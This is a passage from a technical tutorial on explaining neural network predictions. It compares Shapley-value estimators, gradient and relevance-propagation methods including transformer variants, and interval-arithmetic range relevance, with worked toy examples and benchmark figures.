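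LeverageSHAP, Musco and Witter's method, also draws subsets differently from KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large subsets most often. With 100 features, it draws a subset of size 1 about 25 times as often as one of size 50. LeverageSHAP first picks a size, with every size equally likely as in the Shapley formula, and then picks a random subset of that size.

Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets, with ten subsets per feature and 100 runs. They used tree models, for which the exact scores can be computed. On the Communities dataset, the median squared error, as a fraction of the sum of the squared true scores, was 0.088 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.016 for the optimized version in the SHAP software library, and 0.009 for LeverageSHAP. Taking square roots gives relative errors of about 30%, 13% and 10%. Across the datasets, LeverageSHAP had about half the error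 of the optimized version.

Two newer estimators model interactions explicitly. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the sampled values, computes the trees' exact Shapley values, and corrects for what the trees missed. OddSHAP, from the 2026 paper on paired sampling, uses trees to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features, then fits a regression to those. FFD-RD, also recent, evaluates subsets chosen by a fixed design and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators using about 100 subsets per feature. The table gives some of the mean squared errors, in units of 0.00001.

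| Model (number of features) | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP | FFD-RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, text network (14) | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 160 |
| ViT, image network (16) | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 53 |
| Cancer, trees (30) | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.064 |
| NHANES, trees (79) | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 | not reported |

OddSHAP has the best average rank across the benchmark's eight models. For DistilBERT, its scores are typically off by about 0.007, compared with 0.025 for permutation sampling. But the methods rank differently on trees and neural networks. FFD-RD is the most accurate method on the Cancer trees but the least accurate of these five on both networks, because interactions among five or more features are negligible in the trees and strong in the networks.

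Boetius and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using their exact values. On neural networks for tabular data, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP, as it had been on trees. TreeMSR, a tree-based estimator from the same 2025 work as RegressionMSR, did well on some datasets and badly on others. LeverageSHAP with paired sampling therefore looks like the safest starting point for a neural network, although OddSHAP or RegressionMSR will often do better.

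Theory gives only rough guidance on how many subsets to draw. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that a number proportional to $n\log^2 n$ is enough for LeverageSHAP and $n\log^4 n$ for KernelSHAP, but these results leave out constants. According to *Adalina* (2026), the number of evaluations needed to guarantee an error of at most ε with a modified KernelSHAP grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations. Musco and Witter's guarantee also depends on how closely a sum of separate feature effects can match v. A network with strong interactions between features needs more samples, and the user usually doesn't know in advance how strong they are. In practice, the user can increase m until repeated runs agree, and leave two features unranked if their scores differ by less than the scores vary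 between runs.

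## Scores from gradients and backward propagation

The methods in this section use a network's weights as well as its outputs. Training already relies on backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and computes how strongly the output responds to each number inside the network. If backpropagation continues to the input, one backward pass gives a score for every feature, however many there are. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, used this approach to rank the features of a credit-default network over 25,000 samples in 0.5 seconds, compared with 6 hours for LIME.

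### What a gradient measures

The gradient of the class score is the list of its partial derivatives, $\partial s/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when feature i increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Close to the input, the network behaves like a linear function with these rates as its weights:

$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

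At (0.9, 0.8, 0.4), the OR score equals $x_1$ and the AND score equals $x_2$, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0) for the OR network and (0, 1, 0) for the AND network. The earliest gradient heatmaps, called saliency maps, plotted the size of the gradient at each pixel. Horel and colleagues square the derivatives and rescale them to percentages, which gives $x_1$ 100% in the OR network and $x_2$ 100% in the AND network.

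A gradient describes how small changes in the features affect the output, but it does not account for the size of the output. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives (0.9, 0, 0) for OR and (0, 0.8, 0) for AND. In both cases the scores add up to the output, but this does not hold for many other networks.

Gradient × input can give a score of 0 to a feature that affects the output. For example, the network $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5)$ computes the smaller of $x_1$ and 0.5. At $x_1 = 0.9$ the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, yet setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 0.5 to 0. This problem is called saturation. The output rises with $x_1$ until $x_1 = 0.5$ and then stays constant, and the gradient at 0.9 reflects only the constant part. Class probabilities near 1 are saturated in the same way.

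### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017 to deal with saturation. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input, then multiplies by how far each feature moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the capped network with a zero baseline, the derivative is 1 for the first five-ninths of the line and 0 after that. The score for $x_1$ is therefore 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, which is the whole output.

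The scores always add up to s(x) − s(x′). This is the efficiency property of Shapley values, here called completeness. To see why it holds, let g(α) be the class score at fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the Integrated Gradients scores sum to s(x) − s(x′). Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey, and runs one backward pass for each point.

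### Why $x_1$ scores zero in the AND network

With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives scores of (0.9, 0, 0) for OR and (0, 0.8, 0) for AND. The AND result looks wrong because $x_1$ gets a score of 0, even though setting it to 0 changes the class.

The smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$ determines the AND network's output. The straight line runs through the points (0.9α, 0.8α, 0.4α), where $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$ whenever α > 0, so the average derivative for $x_1$ is zero. Setting $x_1$ to 0 follows a different line, from (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) to (0, 0.8, 0.4). On that line, $x_1$ determines the output once it drops below 0.8, and the class changes once it drops below 0.5.

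Saturation has the same explanation. A gradient uses the network's slope at one point, and Integrated Gradients uses the slopes along one line, so each gives zero to a feature that affects the output only outside that point or line. Integrated Gradients works for the capped network because the line from the baseline to the input passes through the region where $x_1$ affects the output, whereas in the AND network that region lies to one side of the line.

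None of this violates the method's axioms, which require a nonzero score for a feature only if the input and baseline differ in that feature alone and the class scores differ. The baseline (0, 0.8, 0.4) differs from the input only in $x_1$, and with it Integrated Gradients gives (0.8, 0, 0). With the all-zero baseline, the zero for $x_1$ correctly reflects that its growth didn't raise the score as all features grew in proportion. A reader who concludes from it that $x_1$ doesn't matter to the network will be wrong. The scores can also change abruptly. If $x_1$ were 0.79 instead of 0.9, the AND output would fall by only 0.01, but the scores would become (0.79, 0, 0).

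### Other baselines and paths

Moving the baseline can change how relevance is divided among the features even if the total stays the same. From (0, 0.4, 0), the AND score still rises from 0 to 0.8, but $x_1$ is now the smaller feature for the first 80% of the line, so the relevance scores are (0.72, 0.08, 0).

Expected Gradients avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging over baselines drawn from the data. The data from the first section contain two inputs, one of which is the input being explained, and it contributes nothing as a baseline. The straight line from the other baseline, (0.1, 0.2, 0.6), to the input crosses from one region to the other at its midpoint, so the first two features both receive nonzero scores. The scores are (0.2, 0.15, 0) for both networks, which for these data equal the Shapley values under the marginal value function.

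The path is also a choice. Any smooth path between the same endpoints gives the same total, but the path affects how that total is divided among the features. If $x_1$ rises from 0 to 0.9 before $x_2$ does, the AND scores are (0, 0.8, 0), and in the reverse order they are (0.8, 0, 0). Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley values for a single baseline, here (0.4, 0.4, 0), so the two methods differ only in the paths they use.

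The usual argument for the straight line is symmetry. If two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, and swapping them never changes the network's output, they get equal scores. Guided Integrated Gradients adapts its path to the gradients along the way, and Sarpong and Commey note that it keeps completeness but loses this symmetry. The symmetry argument doesn't apply to the AND example, though, because the two values, 0.9 and 0.8, are not equal.

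### SmoothGrad

In deep networks, the gradient can vary sharply between neighbouring inputs, which makes saliency maps look speckled. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, using one backward pass per copy. If the gradients keep their signs, this average is the gradient of a blurred version of the network. Many implementations average absolute values instead, which breaks this equivalence.

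The noise can also move the input into a neighbouring region. With a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature, $x_1$ remains larger than $x_2$ in about 76% of the copies. SmoothGrad then gives (0.76, 0.24, 0) for OR and (0.24, 0.76, 0) for AND, so $x_1$ no longer scores zero in the AND network. With a standard deviation of 0.01, its score there is zero again. The user has to choose the noise level, which determines how far from the input the method samples gradients.

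### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, also from 2017, needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the input and on a baseline, and records how much each neuron's value differs between the two runs. Its Rescale rule replaces the derivative of each ReLU with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. In the capped network with a zero baseline, the ReLU's input rises from −0.5 to 0.4 and its output from 0 to 0.4, so the ratio is 0.4/0.9. The score for $x_1$ is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.4/0.9 = 0.5, the same as with Integrated Gradients.

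Rescale also gives (0, 0.8, 0) for the AND network. A second rule, RevealCancel, is for neurons that receive both positive and negative contributions. In the AND network, the ReLU receives +0.9 from $x_1$ and −0.8 from $x_2$. RevealCancel measures how much each contribution changes the ReLU's output when it is added first and when it is added second, then averages the two changes. The contribution from $x_1$ adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so it gets 0.5, and the contribution from $x_2$ gets −0.4. Since the network subtracts the ReLU from $x_1$, the scores are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. These are the Shapley values, and the rule also gives the Shapley values for the OR network. In larger networks the rule averages separately inside each neuron, so in general the result only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network.

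### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It starts with the class score at the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among its own inputs, until it reaches the features. The basic rule, the ε-rule, divides in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

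$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron j, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input i to neuron j, and $z_j$ is the neuron's weighted sum of inputs plus a constant bias. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged.

The AND network has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = x_1 = 0.9$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 0.1$, and its output is $h_1 - h_2 = 0.8$. With ε close to 0, the output's relevance of 0.8 splits into 0.9 for $h_1$ and −0.1 for $h_2$. All of $h_1$'s relevance goes to $x_1$. The weighted sum in $h_2$ is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the share of $x_1$ is 0.9/0.1 = 9 and the share of $x_2$ is −8. Multiplying these shares by $h_2$'s relevance of −0.1 gives −0.9 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and $x_2$ gets 0.8. The relevance in each layer adds up to 0.8, a property called conservation.

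Shares such as 9 and −8 grow without limit as the contributions to a neuron cancel more closely. The γ-rule reduces this by multiplying positive weights by 1 + γ before computing the shares, but it can change the scores completely. With γ = 1, the AND scores become (0.76, 0.04, 0). The scores also depend on how the network is written. The smaller of two numbers also equals $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and the γ-rule gives that version (0, 0.8, 0). Sarpong and Commey list LRP as implementation-invariant under its standard rules, meaning that networks computing the same function get the same scores, but this does not hold if the γ-rule counts as standard.

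Large scores that cancel also appear in real data. *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) passes each input's share of the weighted sum forwards through the network, using the arithmetic of the basic LRP rule in the opposite direction. For a house with a predicted price of about $29,000, the number of rooms contributes +$71,670 and the local pupil–teacher ratio −$24,980. The share of lower-status residents contributes −$8,560, but SHAP gives it +$2,140 for the same prediction. The signs probably differ because Oh's scores start from zero, while SHAP's start from the average prediction. A small share of such residents can lower a price compared with none and raise it compared with the average neighbourhood.

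### When the methods agree

Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with Rescale, and LRP with the ε-rule give identical scores for the OR and AND networks when the baseline is zero. This is true of any ReLU network without bias terms, as long as ε is negligible. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number, so the gradient is the same at every point between zero and the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over these points, so its scores equal gradient × input.

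The methods treat biases differently. The capped network has a bias of −0.5 inside its ReLU and outputs 0.5. Integrated Gradients and Rescale assign this 0.5 to $x_1$. Gradient × input and the ε-rule both give $x_1$ zero, and the ε-rule assigns the 0.5 to the bias. Sarpong and Commey restrict the equivalence between the ε-rule and gradient × input to networks without biases. The two still agree in a ReLU network with biases if the weighted sum in the ε-rule's denominator includes the bias, as in the formula above, but the feature scores no longer add up to the output.

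Rescale and Integrated Gradients agree exactly for networks with one layer of ReLUs, because the Rescale ratio is the ReLU's average slope along the straight line from baseline to input. For deeper networks, Sarpong and Commey report agreement only as the difference between input and baseline becomes small. They also exclude networks with attention or skip connections, and therefore most current architectures.

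### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, from 2016, works on a late layer of a convolutional image network instead of on the pixels. Such a layer consists of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map, uses the averages as weights, and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

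Z is the number of cells in a map. Grad-CAM then enlarges the result to the size of the image. It gives the same heatmaps as an older method, CAM, if the network averages each map and applies one linear layer to the averages. The OR and AND networks have no feature maps, so Grad-CAM doesn't apply to them.

Averaging the gradient can hide which positions matter. Suppose a single map has two cells, both with value 1, and the class score is three times the first minus the second. The gradients are 3 and −1, which average to 1, so Grad-CAM highlights both cells equally although the second lowers the score. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gets 3 and −1.

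### Adapting the rules to transformers

The network behind most current language models, and many image models, is the transformer. It splits its input into tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and combines information from them in attention layers. Each token produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. With d as the length of a key, an attention layer computes

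$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\big(QK^\top/\sqrt{d}\big), \qquad O = AV$$

The attention weights in A determine how much of each token's value goes into the output O. Attention rollout, a popular early explanation method, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. It leaves out the rest of the network, and its heatmaps are the same whichever class the user asks about.

The LRP rule above is for weighted sums, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that gradient × input breaks conservation in attention and in layer normalization, which divides a layer's activations by their standard deviation. Its method, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. Both steps are then linear, and all relevance in attention flows through the values V.

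This leaves no relevance for the queries and keys, which determine where the model attends. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the same treatment of normalization but divide the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. Half therefore goes to the attention weights and continues back through the softmax, with

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

where $x_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ the corresponding output and $R'_i$ that output's relevance. This is gradient × input applied to the softmax alone. It does not conserve relevance, since a softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues treat this part of the output as a bias.

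"AttnLRP: Attention-Aware Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers" tested explanations by removing tokens in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measuring the gap between the effects on the model's output. A larger gap is better. On film reviews classified by the language model LLaMA 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, Integrated Gradients 1.23, SmoothGrad 0.25 and gradient × input 0.12, while random scores got about 0. On an image transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the original CP-LRP 2.53. CP-LRP with the γ-rule reached 6.06, so most of the gain on images came from the γ-rule and little from the new treatment of attention.

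The number of passes AttnLRP needs does not depend on the number of tokens. With a memory-saving technique, it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, while removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each. AttnLRP also gives a relevance score to every hidden neuron. In a small language model completing a sentence about where ice bears live, Achtibat and colleagues found a highly relevant neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the result does not isolate the effect of the cold neuron.

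### Disagreements over attention

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting makes AttnLRP scores depend on the order in which a network performs its operations. Take the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the 4 receives 12 and the other two numbers receive 6 each. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12. Occlusion gives all three numbers 24 in both cases. For two small attention networks that computed identical outputs in a different order, the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

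You et al. also compared the methods with occlusion of single tokens in BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, the correlation with occlusion was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On longer reviews, CP-LRP and AttnLRP were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. These results are some evidence for fixing the attention weights, as CP-LRP does, but occlusion is a questionable standard because it can miss duplicate features.

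Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used a grammar task instead, in which a model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. A good explanation should give the verb's subject a high score. The table gives the proportion of sentences in which part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit, a related method, adds up each layer's contributions to the logit. Arras and colleagues did not adapt it to BERT.

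| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| LRP with attention fixed | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Size of gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The best method depends on the model family, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Gradient × input performs close to random on GPT2-small and not much better on Llama. AttnLRP seems a sensible first choice for Llama-type models, but these results don't justify using it on a new architecture without testing it there.

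Arras and colleagues also proved that LRP and AttnLRP are both forms of gradient × input with modified derivatives. For example, software can split a product equally by treating half of it as a constant during the backward pass. The network's output stays the same, and ordinary backpropagation then produces the relevance scores. This approach ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT, the original AttnLRP software.

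### Successors and current use

Transformers also use positional encodings, numbers that depend on each token's place in the input, to represent token order. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods give these encodings no relevance. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token together with its position and adds the relevance of both. For multiple-choice questions answered by LLaMA 3-8B, one measure of explanation error was 66.4 for AttnLRP, 61.3 for PA-LRP and 61.0 for the relevance of position alone. On image transformers, PA-LRP was worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons that removed the most relevant patches first. PA-LRP also keeps only positive contributions in its final step, so its scores no longer add up to the class score.

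*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, a method meant to avoid writing new rules for each new type of layer. The method defines rules for basic operations on arrays of numbers and applies them to the record of operations that deep learning software already keeps for backpropagation.

Researchers still disagree about whether to treat the attention weights as constants. *Playing the network backward* (2026) introduces DAVE, which does so, as CP-LRP does. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to find which parts of a prompt influence the algorithms a language model writes. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) passes relevance through the attention weights as well as the values. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients now serve mostly as baselines in this work on transformers.

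*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which studies transformers trained on data from individual cells, runs a faithfulness test on several combinations of LRP rules and keeps the best one for each architecture. This is better than copying rules from another model. But because the rules were chosen using this test, their result on it is not independent evidence that the scores are accurate.

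## Scores from the range of values that keep a prediction

Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, consider every value a feature could take, whereas occlusion tries one replacement and a gradient describes only very small changes. They hold the other features fixed, find all the values of the one feature that keep the output in a chosen interval, and measure how much of the feature's range those values fill. If the values fill only a small part of the range, the feature gets a high score.

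### The active set

Let $[x_k]$ be the full range of feature k and O the chosen output interval. The active set of feature k contains the values that keep the output in O:

$$A_k = \{\, z \in [x_k] : s(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1},\,z,\,x_{k+1},\dots,x_n) \in O \,\}$$

It may consist of several separate pieces. Range relevance is one minus the share of the range that the pieces cover together:

$$R_k = 1 - \frac{\text{length of } A_k}{\text{length of } [x_k]}$$

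For the OR and AND networks at (0.9, 0.8, 0.4), let O contain every output of 0.5 or more. A feature's active values are then those that keep the prediction at class 1. For $x_1$, these are [0.5, 1] in the AND network and all of [0, 1] in the OR network, as in the first section. The active sets of $x_2$ are the same. Neither network uses $x_3$, so its whole range is active in both. Range relevance is therefore (0, 0, 0) for OR and (0.5, 0.5, 0) for AND.

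Adam and Likas call a feature's relevance strong when its active set is short, weak when it is long, and null when it covers the feature's whole range. Work on formal explanations, covered later, uses similar terms for different properties.

The simplest way to estimate R is to try random values. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) defines a "necessity score" as the fraction of random changes to one feature that change the model's output, averaged over many inputs. In the AND network, about half of random values for $x_1$ would change the class. But sampling can miss narrow bands of values. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) studied a network that recommends turns to help aircraft avoid collisions. Across one range of distances to another plane, sampling found only weak left turns, but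 an exact calculation found a region of strong left turns within that range. Adam and Likas avoid this problem by calculating with whole intervals of values.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic applies ordinary operations to ranges of numbers. The rules for adding and subtracting are

$$[a,b] + [c,d] = [a+c,\; b+d], \qquad [a,b] - [c,d] = [a-d,\; b-c]$$

Multiplying an interval by a constant multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative. ReLU, like other common building blocks such as tanh and sigmoid, never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends is enough. Carrying out a network's whole computation this way gives an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for the given inputs. A function that returns such an interval is called an inclusion function.

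The guaranteed interval can be much wider than the range of true outputs. For example, if the OR network, $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, has $x_2 = 0.8$ and $x_1$ anywhere in [0, 1], then $x_2 - x_1$ lies in [−0.2, 0.8]. ReLU turns this into [0, 0.8], and adding $x_1$ gives [0, 1.8], but the true outputs run only from 0.8 to 1. To reach 1.8, $x_1$ would have to be 1 in its first appearance in the formula and 0 in its second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two appearances as unrelated, which *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls the dependency problem.

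This looseness grows with the size of the network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analyse it for networks made only of linear layers. If each input can move by r in either direction, two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ let the outputs move by

$$|W_2 W_1|\, r \ \text{ in truth, but by } \ |W_2|\,|W_1|\, r \ \text{ in interval arithmetic,}$$

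where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive. The true figure allows contributions of opposite sign to cancel, and the interval figure does not. In the OR network, when the ReLU's input is positive, $x_1$ reaches the output by two routes with weights 1 and −1. The true effect is 0, but interval arithmetic adds the sizes and gets 2.

Mao and colleagues proved that, in untrained linear networks, the bounds loosen polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and their experiments showed that the theory carries over to ReLU networks. In their small example, proving that one class wins everywhere means showing that the rival's score minus the winner's stays below 0. The true maximum of this difference is −0.3, but the interval bound is 0.6, so the proof fails although the statement is true. Training a network specifically for tight bounds helps but lowers accuracy somewhat. In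 *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that, for any network classifying just three points, interval analysis fails to prove some true specification over those points.

### Bisection

Cutting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds. Adam and Likas do this with SIVIA, short for set inversion via interval analysis. Jaulin and Walter (1993), in *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations*, describe SIVIA as a way to find all the parameter values of a model that are consistent with measured data. Applied to one feature of a classifier, it starts with the feature's full range as a single box and proceeds as follows:

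1. Compute bounds on the output for the box.
2. If the bounds lie entirely inside O, mark the box active.
3. If they lie entirely outside O, mark it inactive.
4. If neither holds and the box is narrower than a tolerance ε, mark it undefined.
5. Otherwise, cut the box in half and repeat the steps for each half.

For $x_1$ in the OR network, with $x_2$ at 0.8, SIVIA needs five boxes.

| Box for $x_1$ | Bounds on $x_2 - x_1$ | Bounds on the output | Result |
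|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | [−0.2, 0.8] | [0, 1.8] | bisect |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.2, 0.3] | [0.5, 1.3] | active |
| [0, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.8] | [0.3, 1.3] | bisect |
| [0, 0.25] | [0.55, 0.8] | [0.55, 1.05] | active |
| [0.25, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.55] | [0.55, 1.05] | active |

The three active boxes cover the whole range, so R = 0. The bounds are loose, since the network can't output more than 1 for these inputs, but they are tight enough to prove that the output is at least 0.5. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* gets tighter bounds by carrying formulas through the network as far as possible. On the box [0, 0.5], the ReLU's input is always positive, so the output simplifies to $x_1 + 0.8 - x_1 = 0.8$ and the box doesn't need to be cut further.

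SIVIA leaves an undefined box for the AND network. It certifies [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1] as active and [0, 0.25] as inactive, but the box [0.25, 0.5] touches the threshold at its right end. Each cut settles the left half and leaves a smaller box that still ends at 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.001, the process stops when the remaining box is 1/1024 wide. The formula for R counts undefined boxes as not active, so R can be too high by up to their share of the range. In this example, R is exactly 0.5.

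A range of length 1 needs at most 2,047 boxes at this tolerance, and usually far fewer. If ten features varied together, there could be about $10^{30}$ boxes of the smallest size. Jaulin and Walter note that computing time rises exponentially with the number of dimensions, and suggest fewer than ten as a realistic limit. In *Reliable estimation of a neural network's domain of validity*, Adam, Karras and colleagues (2015) had earlier used SIVIA to find where in its input space a network can be trusted, with all features free to vary. Varying one feature at a time makes the computation manageable for hundreds of features, but also prevents the method from detecting redundancy.

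For ReLU networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, ExactLine, makes bisection unnecessary. It follows a straight line through the input space and finds each point where a ReLU switches on or off. Between those points the network is linear. In the OR network, the line for $x_1$ has one such point, at 0.8. The output is 0.8 before it and equals $x_1$ after it, so the active set is known exactly and no undefined boxes remain. ExactLine often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units, but it doesn't cover the tanh and sigmoid functions in Adam and Likas's networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur also used it to compute Integrated Gradients exactly on three image classifiers, and found that the usual sampled version had average errors of 25% to 45%.

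### When no box is active

Sometimes SIVIA finds no active box, and the formula then gives R = 1. Adam and Likas replace it with two rules:

- If undefined boxes remain, R = 1. They assume that a few isolated values keep the output in O but that the boxes are too wide to certify them.
- If no undefined boxes remain, R = 0. No value of the feature can bring the output into O, so they treat the feature as irrelevant.

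The second rule can apply only if the current output lies outside O, because when the output is inside O, the active set contains at least the feature's actual value. Adam and Likas expect this rule to matter mainly for output nodes that should stay near 0, and they attribute some of their zero scores to it. But for a correctly classified input, such a node's output is normally in its target interval already, so those zeros more likely come from features whose whole range is active.

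### Experiments on irises

Adam and Likas tested the method on the Iris dataset, which gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They scaled each measurement to between −1 and 1 and trained a network with two hidden units on all the flowers. The network misclassified one flower. They set O to [0.8, 1] for the output node of the species being explained, and the tolerance to 0.001.

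For one versicolor flower, the scores were 0.249 for sepal length, 0 for sepal width, 0.695 for petal length and 0.210 for petal width. The versicolor output would stay at 0.8 or more for any sepal width, 79% of possible petal widths and 75% of possible sepal lengths, but only about 30% of possible petal lengths. Petal length was also the most relevant feature for all three species in this network.

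The misclassified flower, the 84th in the dataset, was a versicolor that the network labelled virginica. For such errors, Adam and Likas use the output interval that a correct answer would require, here [0.8, 1] at the versicolor node. All four measurements necessarily lay outside their active sets, because with the other features fixed, a feature's actual value reproduces the original input, for which the versicolor output is below 0.8. Adam and Likas conclude from this result that each value was incompatible with the other three. The location of the active values is more informative, because moving a single measurement there would raise the versicolor output to at least 0.8.

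In another experiment, Adam and Likas added two features with random values to the data and trained a network of the same design. The random features had no relevance for most flowers and some relevance for a few. Adam and Likas suggest that these few may lie close to a boundary between species. The result is mildly reassuring, but the experiment can't distinguish an error in the scores from a fault in the network. A network can learn to use noise, especially with only 150 training examples, so the nonzero scores may be correct.

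Increasing the number of hidden units from two to eight changed the explanations completely. Sepal length and sepal width now had zero relevance for every flower of the third species, setosa. For virginica, they had more relevance than in the smaller network, and their active sets split into many pieces.

### Experiments on handwritten digits

The second dataset was MNIST, which consists of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units and classified 96.90% of the test images correctly. For some of the correctly classified images, Adam and Likas ran SIVIA on each pixel separately and drew the scores as a heatmap. Most of the relevant pixels lay along the edges of the digit or inside its strokes. Several lay some distance from the digit, and Adam and Likas did not determine why.

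The choice of output interval may explain some of these distant pixels. If the network gave the correct digit a probability of 0.995, O was [0.995, 1], so a pixel value counted as active only if the probability stayed the same or rose. Most pixels in a digit image are background, at the dark end of their range. If brightening such a pixel always lowers the probability, even by a millionth, only its present value is active. The active set then has zero length, an undefined box remains, and the pixel gets the maximum score of 1. If brightening it always raises the probability, the whole range is active and the exact score is 0. In both cases, the score depends on the direction of the effect, not its size.

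Adam and Likas ran no faithfulness test and left comparisons with other methods to future work. Their experiments show that the method runs on small networks and gives plausible pictures, but not that it ranks features better than occlusion, which needs only one extra call to the network per feature.

### Redundant features score zero

The result (0, 0, 0) for the OR network misrepresents what the prediction depends on. Setting both $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 flips the class, but the method gives them the same score as the unused $x_3$. If $x_2$ were 0.3 instead of 0.8, $x_1$ would score 0.5.

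Occlusion has the same weakness. Trying every value of a feature instead of one replacement doesn't help, because all of these inputs leave the duplicate unchanged. A certified range relevance of 0 means that no change to that feature alone, within its assumed range, can move the output outside O. Occlusion can't guarantee this. But a score of 0 for each of two features doesn't show that a user can ignore both together. Showing that would require ranges for several features at once, which the next section covers.

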